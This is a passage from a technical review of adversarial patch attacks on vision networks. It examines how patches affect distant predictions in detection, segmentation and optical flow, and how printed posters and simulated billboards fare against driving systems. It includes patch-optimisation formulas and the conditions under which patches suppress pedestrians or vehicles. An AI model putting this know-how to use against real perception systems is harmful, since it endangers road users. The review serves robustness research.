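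The remaining loss of 11 points has several possible causes. Features inside the box already draw on pixels outside it, because earlier layers have mixed neighbouring positions. The penalty also limits the share of the gradient outside the box, not its absolute size. It measures gradients on ordinary training images, where a connection that a patch could exploit may be inactive. Part of the improvement could also be illusory, since a penalty on gradients can make a patch harder to train without making the detector safer, and a stronger attack might reverse some of the gain.

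Networks can be trained to rely less on context without losing much accuracy. Shetty and colleagues improved their network slightly with object-removal training. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector after adding about 11,000 images with altered backgrounds or with objects moved, resized or rotated. Depending on the mix of edits, its average precision on ordinary images improved by 1.1% to 2.6%, and it missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects. These results make out-of-context training look more practical than Saha and colleagues' 11-point loss of clean mAP suggests, but neither experiment measured resistance to patches.

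Saha and colleagues also tried to detect or weaken the patch itself. They trained a small classifier to recognise patched images, and it was 98.27% accurate. When they trained new patches to fool this classifier as well, its accuracy fell to 5.54%, and the patches still reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 57.66%. Blurring each image raised mAP from 56.24% to 71.53%, but patches trained with the blur applied lowered it to 53.25%.

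### Forcing a chosen label at a distance

Mirsky attempted a more precise attack, in which the patch makes a segmentation network predict a chosen class at a chosen location. Mirsky argued that such a patch imitates contextual features, such as the water beside a boat, which raises a network's confidence that the object is a boat.

The method optimises

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,l,s}\ \mathcal L\big(S(A(x,P,l,s))\odot m,\ t\big)$$

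where A pastes the patch P into image x at location l and scale s, and S is the segmentation network. The mask m keeps only the chosen class's probabilities around the target, and t holds the values that the attacker wants there. For street scenes, the loss $\mathcal L$ was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

A patch that had to work in many positions was difficult to train, so Mirsky started with a small range of positions and expanded it by a pixel whenever the patch reached a set success rate. In a test with 70,000 driving images, this method soon overtook training that used the full range from the start, and led by 35%.

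Mirsky let the patches' pixel values go outside the valid range of 0 to 255 to study how far a patch's influence could reach, according to the version published in 2023. This gave them a major advantage over real patches, because printers, cameras and ordinary image files cannot reproduce such values. The average success rate of up to 93% on the four most successful classes therefore doesn't show what a valid patch could do, especially as clipping pixel values to the valid range had greatly weakened DPatch.

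### Size, distance and class

Most of Mirsky's tests used CamVid, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. The main network under attack combined an EfficientNet-B7 encoder with a feature pyramid network (FPN), a decoder that merges features from several scales. The images were about 480 pixels wide, and the standard patch was 80 pixels wide and about 120 pixels to the right of the target. An attack counted as successful if at least 80% of the target pixels took the chosen label. Mirsky excluded images whose target already had that label.

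With three minutes of training per image, the attack worked best for "road", which the network already predicted at the target in 77% of clean images. It also produced "building" in about 65% of attempts and "tree" in about 50%, although the network almost never predicted either class there without a patch.

Larger patches were more effective. A patch generally had to be 60 to 75 pixels wide to work at all, and at 100 pixels nearly every attack succeeded.

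Mirsky tested the effect of distance by moving the patch from near the centre of the image towards the bottom right corner. The attack stayed highly effective for all classes for about the first 62% of that path, then weakened sharply for tree and sky. Mirsky suggested that the corner had fewer contextual features for the patch to exploit when imitating those classes. Each step changed both the distance and the part of the scene beneath the patch, so the test can't separate their effects.

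A patch controlled a square 20 pixels wide best when it was trained on a target about three times as wide. Much larger targets failed because the patch had to change too many labels. Mirsky observed that patches tended to extend existing regions, such as by making a car larger, and had more trouble creating an isolated object.

Success also depended on the target's location. Patches easily produced "road" almost anywhere below the horizon but had difficulty producing "building" at the top centre of the image, where buildings rarely appear. Results for "car" were uneven.

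Mirsky then trained universal patches, 50 to 80 pixels wide, to work anywhere in the bottom right quarter of the image. On new images, the tree patch succeeded about 98% of the time and the building patch about 25%, while the car patch largely failed. The tree patch did much better than patches fitted to single images, which had succeeded only half the time. Training time probably explains part of the difference, because universal patches could train for 4 to 24 hours instead of three minutes.

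The patches were also easy to notice in the network's output because they disrupted the labels around them. When Mirsky required all the other labels to stay the same, the patches had less influence on the target.

### Different architectures and detectors

To compare architectures, Mirsky combined eight encoders with four decoders and attacked all 32 networks. Every network was vulnerable for at least one of the four target classes. PSPNet was the least susceptible decoder on average, followed by Linknet, Unet++ and FPN. The most resistant encoder was DPN-68, which combines two ways of reusing features from earlier layers.

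Mirsky attributed the high vulnerability of FPN and Unet++ to skip connections, which carry features past intermediate layers. But Linknet also has skip connections, and it ranked second lowest in vulnerability. PSPNet's rank is also unexpected, because its pooling gathers context from the whole scene and Nakka and Salzmann had found it highly vulnerable. Mirsky's ranking may partly reflect how quickly patches could be trained against each network, since each attack used only ten images and three minutes of training per image.

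For the transfer test, Mirsky applied the universal patches, without retraining them, to 36 other networks. The paper's results section gives success rates of 11% to 37%, which conflicts with the maximum of 25.3% in its summary. The patches worked best on Unet++ and Linknet, although Mirsky had trained them on a network with an FPN decoder.

Mirsky trained a patch to make the detector YOLOv3 detect a person in the middle of the road. The training set contained 30,000 driving images, and the patch could appear anywhere in the bottom right quarter of each image. It succeeded 85% of the time when it was 60 to 70 pixels wide and 80% when it was 50 to 60 pixels wide.

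This attack targeted the coarsest of YOLOv3's three output grids, which detects large objects. The two finer grids were much harder to attack, perhaps because they depend less on distant context. Raising the probability of a particular class was also harder than raising the objectness score at an arbitrary location.

### Evidence for and against imitation

The retraining experiments are the strongest evidence that context reliance matters. When Saha and colleagues weakened the link between objects and their surroundings in the training data, the patch lost most of its effect, although the architecture hadn't changed. But this result doesn't show that the patch imitated a real scene. In the formula s = o + wc, reducing w weakens both imitation and flooding, because a given c then has less effect on the score.

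The pattern of successful targets in Mirsky's tests is weaker evidence. Labels were easiest to produce where the class usually occurs, as expected if the patch supplied contextual cues. However, a network's score for "road" is probably already fairly high below the horizon, even at pixels with another label, so a smaller push is enough to change the label there, whether it comes from imitation or flooding.

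Other results fit poorly with the idea that patches work by imitating scene context. Saha and colleagues' out-of-context control patch had almost no effect, so unusual content in the corner was not enough to mislead the detector. An optimised patch could still produce contextual features more strongly than any natural image of that size, but it would then work partly by overwhelming the network with strong activations.

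Mirsky's 2021 preprint contains more direct evidence of flooding. Patches worked better when their pixel values could exceed the valid range. Mirsky attributed this to larger inputs saturating the network's activations and so exploiting weaker contextual connections. This corresponds to the case with w = 0.1, in which the attacker needs an extreme value of c. Because the experiments allowed out-of-range pixel values, they may exaggerate the role of flooding in attacks with valid colours.

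The patches also had effects that ordinary context would be unlikely to produce. In one demonstration, Mirsky made a street-scene network label a region of a slice of bread, shaped like a conference logo, as a tree. Real surroundings might make the "tree" label more likely, but they would not give the labeled region the outline of a logo.

The patches had low success rates on networks other than the one they were trained on, which also suggests that they depended heavily on details of that network. All of Mirsky's networks learned from the same street scenes, so they probably learned many of the same associations between objects and settings. If the patches had mainly imitated those settings, they would probably have worked on most of the other networks.

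Mirsky found that the attack on YOLOv3 worked even when the rest of the image was blank, while the attacks on segmentation networks did not. Mirsky could not explain the difference. The YOLOv3 result shows that the patch doesn't always need existing features in the scene to build on. The patch could still be imitating context, because it could supply all the contextual evidence itself, and a blank image contains nothing to contradict it. The segmentation result fits Mirsky's observation that the patches used against those networks mostly extended regions already in the image.

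Capping the magnitude of the features that leave the patch at the largest values found in ordinary images, then retraining the patch, would help distinguish the two mechanisms. Imitation should still work under the cap, while flooding should become much weaker. Repeating the test on detectors trained with and without out-of-context objects would show how much of the remaining effect depends on learned context.

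## Does a larger receptive field cause the vulnerability?

Remote attacks need a large receptive field, but the experiments do not show that size alone makes a network easier to attack. In segmentation and detection, the most vulnerable networks usually had strong long-range connections, but they also tended to differ from the others in several other ways. In optical flow, which estimates motion between video frames, widening one part of the receptive field made networks more robust to patches.

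The argument that blames field size has four premises:

1. A patch can change a prediction only if it lies in that prediction's theoretical receptive field.
2. When fields are larger, a patch lies in the fields of more predictions.
3. The patch's influence is still strong at those distances.
4. The trained network lets that influence change its answer.

If all four hold, larger receptive fields let a patch change more predictions. Definition and geometry determine whether a patch lies in a receptive field, but it takes experiments to find out how strongly the patch influences the network and whether it changes the network's answer. Two networks with equally large receptive fields can differ in both respects.

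### How many predictions a patch can reach

Suppose a network makes one prediction per pixel, each with a receptive field r pixels wide. A patch p pixels wide then overlaps the fields of up to (p + r − 1)² predictions. If the fields are 17 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch in a 224×224 image overlaps those of up to 2,304 predictions, about 5% of the total. If the fields are 483 pixels wide, as in ResNet-50, the patch overlaps the field of every prediction.

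Even when receptive fields are small, a large enough patch can influence as many features as a small patch does when the fields are large. *PatchGuard* gives the example of BagNet-17, a classifier whose local features each depend on only 17×17 pixels. A 192-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image still overlaps the receptive field of every feature.

Once every receptive field covers the whole image, as in many modern networks, widening the fields further doesn't expose any more predictions to a patch. The ConvNeXt and DeiT models that Yuan and colleagues compared both used pooling that connects every output to the whole image, so the number of exposed predictions cannot explain why the attacker scored 5.86% on one and 79.16% on the other.

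Yuan and colleagues based their argument on the effective field, which was much wider in the models with global attention. But the effective field measures how strongly distant pixels affect an output, so the claim that distant patches work better on networks with wide effective fields is nearly circular. It isn't entirely circular, because the effective field describes small changes to clean images and a patch makes large ones. However, it doesn't identify which part of the architecture or training is responsible for the vulnerability.

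### Why a wider field can weaken a patch

A wider field also brings in more unaltered pixels, which can dilute the patch's effect. Suppose each output is the plain average of a feature over a square of positions, and its label changes when the average shifts by more than 1 unit. A patch covers 10×10 positions and raises the feature by 10 units at each.

If the averaging square is 20 positions wide, the patch lies wholly inside the squares of 121 outputs. It shifts each of them by 100 × 10 / 400 = 2.5 units, and they all change label. If the square is 100 positions wide, the patch lies wholly inside the squares of 8,281 outputs, but it shifts each by only 0.1 units, and none of them changes label.

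Suppose instead that the patch can raise the feature by 1,000 units. With the narrow square, it changes all 841 outputs it touches. With the wide square, it changes more than 8,000. Widening the field therefore makes the network less vulnerable to a patch with modest features but more vulnerable to one with extreme features. Attention makes this greater vulnerability more likely, because the influence of a patch that attracts high weights is no longer proportional to its area.

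Nakka and Salzmann found PSPNet highly vulnerable, whereas Mirsky found it the least susceptible decoder. Dilution may account for some of this disagreement, because Nakka and Salzmann's noise could fill all the background beyond a minimum distance, while Mirsky's standard patch covered only about 4% of the frame.

The two rankings also conflict less than they seem to. Nakka and Salzmann compared PSPNet with a plain FCN, while Mirsky compared it with decoders such as FPN and Unet++, which also combine features from several scales. PSPNet could easily be more vulnerable than FCN and less vulnerable than Unet++.

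### What the trained network does with distant evidence

Training can change a network's vulnerability without changing its receptive field. When Saha and colleagues trained YOLOv2 on objects pasted into unrelated scenes, their corner patch lost about three quarters of its effect, although the architecture was unchanged.

A wide field also doesn't force a network to rely heavily on context. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied RepLKNet, a convolutional classifier with kernels up to 31×31. They replaced the background behind each object with one from another image of either the same class or a random class. RepLKNet's accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones, compared with drops of 7.3 points for ResNet-50 and 6.8 for a large vision transformer. BiT,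 a convolutional network with small kernels, lost 4.6 points, so reliance on the background didn't consistently rise or fall with field size.

### What the comparisons hold constant

Most of the evidence comes from networks that differ in more than their fields.

| Comparison | Change to the field | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, nine segmentation models | No attention, windowed attention or global attention | Backbone, decoder, depth and accuracy, in varying combinations |
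| Nakka and Salzmann, FCN and PSPNet | Pyramid pooling added | Extra layers, higher accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues, detector with and without a non-local block | One attention layer added | A few more weights, slightly higher accuracy |
| Saha and colleagues, YOLOv2 with 1×1 late filters | Field narrowed to about 180 pixels | Far fewer weights, accuracy down by 17 points |

Huang and colleagues compared two detectors that differ less from each other than the models compared in the other studies. But both detectors already had large theoretical receptive fields, so the experiment is evidence more about attention than about receptive field size.

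Saha and colleagues changed the size of the receptive field, but this left the patch outside the field of most outputs. Their result therefore does not show how vulnerability changes with field size when the patch remains inside the field.

Yuan and colleagues don't specify whether their FCN's ResNet-101 backbone used dilated layers, so we can't use the network's low vulnerability to judge the effect of dilation.

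### The dispute over optical flow

An optical flow network estimates how far and in which direction each pixel moved between two video frames. The usual score is end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true movements.

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) pasted a circular patch at the same place in both frames and trained it to reverse the estimated motion. They tested it on driving scenes resized to 1,280×384 pixels. A patch 25 pixels wide, 0.1% of the image, doubled the error of the FlowNetC network from 14.56 to 29.07. A patch 153 pixels wide raised it to 95.32.

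Much of this damage occurred away from the patch. Patches covering about 0.5% of the image disturbed the estimates in up to half of it. With a patch trained to work on several networks, FlowNetC's error was 86.12 over the whole image and 80.69 when Ranjan and colleagues left out the area under the patch.

FlowNetC has an encoder that shrinks the image and a decoder that enlarges the result. Three other networks, which estimate motion coarsely and then refine it at higher resolutions, had at most 13% more error under attack. Ranjan and colleagues therefore blamed the encoder-decoder design. They also gave FlowNetC two copies of a noise image containing the patch, so the correct motion was zero everywhere. The encoder spread the patch's signal across the entire feature map, and the decoder amplified it.

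Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, rejected that diagnosis. FlowNetS has the same encoder-decoder design, but a patch 102 pixels wide raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.35, even at the worst position in the image. The same test raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 52.66. (Schrodi and colleagues had also corrected the scaling of the input images. Ranjan and colleagues' scaling did not match the networks' training and had exaggerated the damage, but FlowNetC remained vulnerable after the correction.)

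Unlike FlowNetS, FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which compares the features at each position in one frame with those at nearby positions in the other. A strong match indicates where that part of the scene moved. Schrodi and colleagues ran FlowNetC on attacked frames but replaced the correlation layer's output with the output recorded for a random-noise patch. The error fell from 25.95 to 12.67, close to its level without an attack. Replacing the features that bypass the correlation layer did not help.

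Researchers traced FlowNetC's weakness to the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in estimating motion. When moving stripes are seen through a small opening, their movement is ambiguous because each stripe looks like the next. The optimised patches contained repeating patterns, and the features that enter FlowNetC's correlation layer have receptive fields only 31 pixels wide. Inside a large patch, many of those fields contain only the pattern, so they match equally well in several places. Later layers then spread the false matches into the surrounding image.

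To test this, Schrodi and colleagues drew a patch of black and white stripes by hand, without optimisation. The table shows the errors with a 102-pixel-wide striped patch at its worst position.

| Network | Field before correlation | Error, no patch | Error, striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 pixels | 11.50 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 103 pixels | 9.95 | 13.08 |
| PWC-Net | 631 pixels | 12.55 | 16.87 |
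| RAFT | 106 pixels | 5.86 | 8.69 |
| RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder | 31 pixels | 5.84 | 10.50 |
| RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder and no context encoder | 31 pixels | 6.33 | 19.12 |

The stripes did nearly as much damage to FlowNetC as an optimised patch. The effect of patch width also fits the explanation. At a typical position, a striped patch 25 pixels wide, narrower than FlowNetC's receptive field, raised the error only from 11.50 to 11.66. A 51-pixel patch raised it to 15.81 and a 153-pixel patch to 30.97, although wider patches also cover more of the scene.

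Schrodi and colleagues built Robust FlowNetC, a version of FlowNetC with more layers before the correlation step. They also trained it with a newer method, which may account for some of its improvement. Across six encoders with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels, larger fields generally gave lower errors under attack. The two encoders with 5×5 kernels did not follow this trend, so field size was not the only factor.

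The dilation test is a cleaner comparison, because dilation widens the field without adding layers or weights. With a dilation rate of 8, a 102-pixel optimised patch produced an error of 23.4 and a random-noise patch produced 23.32, so the adversarial pattern added almost nothing to the error. Dilation also made the network less accurate, with an error of 18.81 even without a patch.

The altered versions of RAFT complicate the explanation. When Schrodi and colleagues gave RAFT an encoder with a narrow receptive field, it became only slightly more vulnerable. The error rose sharply only when they also removed the context encoder, which passes image information to later layers, bypassing the correlation step. A narrow field seems to have mattered most when the network had no other source of context.

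These findings are compatible with the evidence from segmentation, because long-range connections can still spread damage. In FlowNetC, a narrow receptive field before the matching step produces the error, and the connections after that step spread it outwards. The flow experiments show, however, that a larger receptive field does not always make a network more vulnerable. Segmentation networks have no step that matches two frames, so a larger field may not protect them in the same way.

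The robustness of the wide-field flow networks also has limits. Schrodi and colleagues could make them output almost any motion they chose, including a field in the shape of the number 42, by adding faint noise to both entire frames. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) argues that earlier attacks on flow networks were either weak or didn't effectively limit the perturbation. A stronger patch attack might exploit weaknesses that stripes don't.

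### Wide fields without attention

Networks with very large kernels have wide receptive fields but no attention, so they help separate their effects. Chen and colleagues trained the same small ConvNeXt classifier with five kernel sizes, from 3×3 to 51×51. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 79.4% to 81.6%. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, it rose from 5.2% to 10.7%. Most of the improvement was already present at 13×13.

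Larger kernels helped even more when part of the object was missing. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the tiles containing half of the foreground information, RepLKNet lost 25.1 points of accuracy, while a version retrained with 3×3 kernels instead of large ones lost 61.8. This supports the view that a network can use clean evidence from the wider context to make up for a damaged region.

Blank tiles are not adversarial, however. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) reports that an architecture designed to tolerate occlusion also resisted black-box patch attacks, which suggests that one model can do both. But in Gu and colleagues' white-box tests, DeiT coped better than ResNet with naturally corrupted tiles and much worse with optimised ones. Chen and colleagues' own attacks used noise over the whole image rather than patches. The ConvNeXt model was the least vulnerable of the nine in Yuan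 and colleagues' patch test, but ConvNeXt's standard kernels are only 7×7, and the model's effective receptive field was fairly small.

The same networks can even rank in opposite orders under whole-image noise and under patches. Windowed attention did worse than global attention in Mao and others' noise tests but better in Yuan and colleagues' patch tests. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the different attacks and to Mao and others having tested classifiers instead of segmentation networks.

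Later results can distinguish between those two explanations. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked the same classifiers with faint noise over the whole image and with Patch-Fool, which alters one or more 16×16 tiles. The table shows the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

| Model | How it connects distant tiles | Whole-image noise | One altered tile | Four altered tiles |
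|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Global attention | 16.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Swin-T | Windowed attention | 7.3 | 40.3 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-T | State-space scan | 28.3 | 50.7 | 11.5 |
| DeiT-B | Global attention | 21.6 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Swin-B | Windowed attention | 21.6 | 43.7 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-B | State-space scan | 33.8 | 59.7 | 10.2 |

Among the smaller models, global attention did better than windowed attention against noise but far worse against a single tile. Both tests used the same task, so the change of attack was enough to reverse the ranking. The larger DeiT (global) and Swin (windowed) models tied against noise, but Swin again did better against the tile.

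VMamba is a state-space model, which reads the tiles in sequence and keeps a running memory. At step t, it updates the memory h with the new tile x and produces an output y:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

A patch's contribution is multiplied by $\bar A$ at every later step. If $\bar A$ is 0.99, about 61% of the contribution remains after 50 tiles, but if $\bar A$ is 0.9, only 0.5% remains. The model computes each $\bar A$ from the image and scans both horizontally and vertically. Its receptive field can therefore be very wide, but a patch's signal has to pass through every tile along the way, whereas attention can carry it to a distant tile in one step.

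Du and colleagues concluded that VMamba has a wider receptive field than Swin. They inferred this indirectly, from VMamba coping better than Swin when they deleted scattered pixels and worse when they deleted the same number of pixels as whole tiles. If they are right, the network with the wider field was also more robust to patches. The result with whole tiles also counts against the idea that a wider field always helps a network work around missing regions. Du and colleagues suggested that missing tiles interrupt VMamba's scan.

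VMamba's advantage may come partly from attacks that are poorly suited to it. Blocking the gradient through one of its internal parameters during the whole-image attack reduced VMamba-B's accuracy from 33.8% to 23.2%, close to Swin-B's 21.6%. The standard attack had therefore missed much of the model's weakness, and Patch-Fool may have done the same. Patch-Fool also optimizes for attention to the altered tile, but VMamba has no attention weights.

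None of these classifier tests measures an effect on a separate target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) also covers detection and segmentation, but it tests those tasks with image corruptions such as noise and blur.

### An experiment that would isolate field size

A controlled test needs segmentation networks that differ only in how far information can travel. Transformers suit this because a mask can limit how far each position attends without changing the number of weights. Researchers could train three versions of a 12-layer transformer, with attention reaching one, two or four positions per layer, so that their receptive fields extend 12, 24 or 48 positions in each direction. All three would use the same data, training method and decoder, and training each with several random seeds would show how much results vary by chance.

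The researchers would then run a distance sweep on every network, with a newly trained patch and a plain control at each distance.

The most informative targets are those close enough to the patch that it falls within their receptive field in every version of the network. All three networks connect a pedestrian to a patch 10 positions away, so a wider field creates no new exposure. If the attack still works better on the networks with larger receptive fields, then shorter paths or stronger long-range influence must be increasing the vulnerability. If it works less well on them, the additional clean evidence is probably diluting the patch's effect.

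The networks with larger receptive fields would probably be more accurate, so the researchers should also compare checkpoints with equal accuracy. Training a second set of networks on objects pasted into unrelated scenes would show how much of any difference in vulnerability comes from learning to rely on context.

Chen and colleagues' five ConvNeXt classifiers, which differ only in kernel size, could serve as backbones for a convolutional version of the test. The decoder would have to avoid global pooling, which would connect every pixel to every other regardless of kernel size.

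## Remote patches in physical scenes and driving systems

Most of the attacks described so far altered image files. A physical attack has to work after the patch is printed and photographed, and the patch's effect must still spread across the image to the target. Printed patches have changed a segmentation network's output outdoors, but in the best-documented test the errors stayed mostly near the patch.

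### From an image file to a street

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can hold. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a September 2026 study, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that their average chroma, a measure of vividness, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. The study then trained patches that differed only in the colours they could use. Restricting patches to printable colours weakened the attack on some networks but strengthened it on three of the six standard segmentation networks.

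Cameras also lose fine detail. The study's decals were 2 metres wide and made up of 256×256 cells. At a height where one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, a decal is about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven cells. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches on street scenes in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). According to the supplementary material, smoothing from printing and photography mattered more than unprintable colours.

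Together, these limits can remove most of an attack's strength. In the 2026 study, the success rate of 1.2-metre decals against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1% when the decals also had to use a restricted palette, avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary design.

The camera's viewpoint also matters. In simulated aerial images, larger decals succeeded 28.9% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead, but never when it was more than 60 degrees away. With the camera nearly overhead, they succeeded 69.1% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Time of day had less effect, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

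A patch shrinks in the image as the camera moves away. For a patch of width L at distance d, seen straight on by a camera whose focal length is f pixels, the width in the image is

$$L_{\text{px}}=\frac{fL}{d}$$

Suppose the camera's focal length f is 1,000 pixels and its images are 2,048×1,024 pixels. A poster 2 metres wide and 1 metre high covers 50×25 pixels from 40 metres away, or 0.06% of the image. From 10 metres away, it covers 200×100 pixels, or about 1%.

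As the camera approaches a remote patch, both the patch and its gap to the target grow in the image. If a pedestrian stands 3 metres to the side of the poster, the gap grows from 75 to 300 pixels over the same approach. In a network where influence fades over a fixed number of pixels, the patch is then larger but must act over a longer distance. The gap matters less in a network with global pooling or attention. If the pedestrian and the poster are at different distances from the camera, their relative positions in the image also change from frame to frame, whereas a sticker on the pedestrian would move with the pedestrian.

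### Suppressing every object in view

Lee and Kolter trained their 2019 patch to make YOLOv3 miss every object in the image, wherever the patch appeared. They tested it on the COCO validation photographs, placing it at random positions and limiting its colours to the valid range. The table gives the detector's mAP at three confidence thresholds, below which it discards boxes.

| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
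|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

In their conclusion, Lee and Kolter describe a fall in the detector's mAP from 55.4% to single digits, but this compares scores at different thresholds. At a fixed threshold, the patch removed between 75% and 82% of the mAP. They also report scores of 0.25% and below, but those came from patches with invalid colours, which cannot be printed.

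Not all of this loss came from the patch acting at a distance, because it covered between 3.7% and 8.3% of the image and could land on the objects it was meant to hide. It also attracted most of the detector's candidate boxes, so false detections at the patch may have lowered the score further. The table has no results for a plain patch for comparison. The highest remaining average precision was for two of the classes that matter most in driving, cars at the 0.001 threshold (34.7%) and people at the 0.5 threshold (23.1%).

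Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam in natural light. YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects the patch did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The effect was weaker on objects farther from the patch. A patch at the side of the view had to be larger to suppress distant detections, and it failed against objects the detector had found with high confidence.

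Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration was early evidence that a printed patch can have a remote effect, but they gave no success rate or number of trials. They suggested that a sign on a sidewalk might hide every pedestrian and vehicle from an autonomous car. The demonstration only weakly supports that idea, because a sheet of paper close to a webcam fills much more of the view than such a sign usually would.

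### Simulated billboards

Nesti and colleagues tested street-scene segmentation at three levels of realism: patches pasted into Cityscapes images, patches on billboards in the CARLA driving simulator, and a printed poster outdoors. They focused on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three convolutional networks designed to run fast enough for a moving car. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) extended the work with pairs of patches and targeted attacks.

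In the simulator, Nesti and colleagues applied each 3.75 by 7.5 metre patch to a billboard as a texture, so the software rendered it with the scene's perspective and lighting. For the strongest simulated attack, they trained each patch for one billboard, using the exact positions of the billboard and camera. The table shows mIoU with a random patch and then with an optimised one.

| Network | Cityscapes, patch covers 2.1% of image | Cityscapes, 8.6% | Simulator, scene 1 | Simulator, scene 2 | Simulator, scene 3 |
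|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| BiSeNet | 0.67 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.44 → 0.31 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| DDRNet | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.46 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.59 |

The optimised patterns lowered the networks' scores by 7 to 43 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 2 to 13 points in the simulator. The two settings are not strictly comparable because the Cityscapes scores exclude pixels under the patch, while the simulator scores include them, and the billboards' share of the image varied with the car's position.

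Success on image files did not reliably predict success in the simulator. Patches trained at one fixed position did the most damage on Cityscapes, cutting DDRNet's mIoU to as little as 0.09. But on the simulated billboards, mIoU with patches trained this way was within 0.02 of mIoU with random patches.

Nesti and colleagues also attacked PSPNet, but only on Cityscapes, because the network is too slow for real-time use. A patch covering 3.8% of the image reduced its mIoU from 0.73 to 0.23, and one covering 8.6% reduced it from 0.67 to 0.01. In their example images, the patch ruined PSPNet's entire output but distorted the output of ICNet and DDRNet only near the patch. The effect on BiSeNet was in between. This agrees with Nakka and Salzmann's finding that PSPNet is highly vulnerable to distant changes. The more realistic tests did not include PSPNet, the network with the clearest remote effect.

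Two patches often did more damage than one with the same total area. For the largest size, ICNet's mIoU on Cityscapes was 0.43 with one patch and 0.21 with two. Rossolini and colleagues placed the single patch near the centre of the image and the pair near the centres of the left and right halves. This roughly halved the horizontal distance from the farthest pixels to the nearest patch, so the greater damage doesn't show that the patches' influence reached further.

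The targeted attacks are closer to the most safety-critical case, in which one kind of object disappears. Rossolini and colleagues used two patches to make the networks relabel pedestrians as the nearest other class. Patches trained for a single image lowered the IoU for pedestrians on average from 0.65 to 0.26 in DDRNet and from 0.48 to 0.19 in ICNet. Universal patches, which are trained to work on any image, barely lowered it, from 0.89 to 0.88 in DDRNet and from 0.76 to 0.73 in ICNet. The only universal attack that worked well made DDRNet label road as sidewalk, which cut the IoU for road from 0.98 to 0.12.

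A printed patch needs some of this generality because the view changes as the car moves. But the view changes much less along one stretch of road than between unrelated street scenes, so a patch made for a single location may work better than the universal results suggest.

### The printed poster

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues trained a patch against ICNet on 1,000 dashboard camera images from their own city, printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster, and filmed it from a car. The poster changed a substantial area of the label map around it, but a printed random pattern did not. Labels far from the poster stayed the same.

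Rossolini and colleagues had no correct labels for these streets, so they could not calculate mIoU, and the percentage by which the effect weakened outdoors is unknown. They compared each frame with a copy in which white pixels covered the poster, and counted the pixels outside the poster whose predicted label differed. Fewer than 15% differed in the earlier frames, when the poster was farther away, and the share rose as the car approached. This measure includes pixels right beside the poster, and the white rectangle may itself have changed some labels.

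Nesti and colleagues concluded that the weak results in the simulator and outdoors cast doubt on the practical importance of such attacks. They are more cautious in their supplementary material, where they note that the poster was smaller than a legal billboard. The poster covered 2 square metres, while the patches on the simulated billboards covered 28. They also tested only one network outdoors, ICNet, which was among those whose errors had stayed close to the patch on Cityscapes.

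Other physical tests found stronger effects on objects separate from the patch. Huang and colleagues' printed patches often hid a stop sign from a detector with a non-local block, and Cao and colleagues' 2021 road patch hid a vehicle. The outdoor poster is therefore good evidence that ICNet's errors were mostly local, but we can infer little from it about networks with stronger long-range connections.

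### Errors around a manhole cover

*Adversarial Manhole* tested a patch that resembles a manhole cover and measured how far its effect spread over the road. The attack targeted DDRNet and Monodepth2, a network that estimates distances from a single camera image. All the images came from CARLA.

The patch changed the labels of 96% of the road pixels it covered. The total area of mislabeled road was 1.02 times the patch's area, so the errors outside the patch covered an area only about 6% of the patch's size. Distance estimates were affected over a much wider area. The road area with a distance error above 25% was 2.34 times the patch's area, so more than half of it lay outside the patch. These errors tended to extend from the patch to the bottom of the image.

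The segmentation errors probably stayed local because the attack's training objective rewarded errors only under the patch. For comparison, the study also trained a patch with Nesti and colleagues' method, which rewards errors only outside the patch. This patch changed just 40% of the labels underneath it, but the total area of wrong labels was 0.95 times the patch's area, so more than half of the errors must have been outside it. Both tests used the same network, DDRNet. A small error area may therefore mean only that the attacker did not train for a wider effect.

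Monodepth2's distance errors spread even though the attack was not trained to spread them, perhaps because estimating distance depends more on the overall layout of the scene. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task.

### Decals photographed from above

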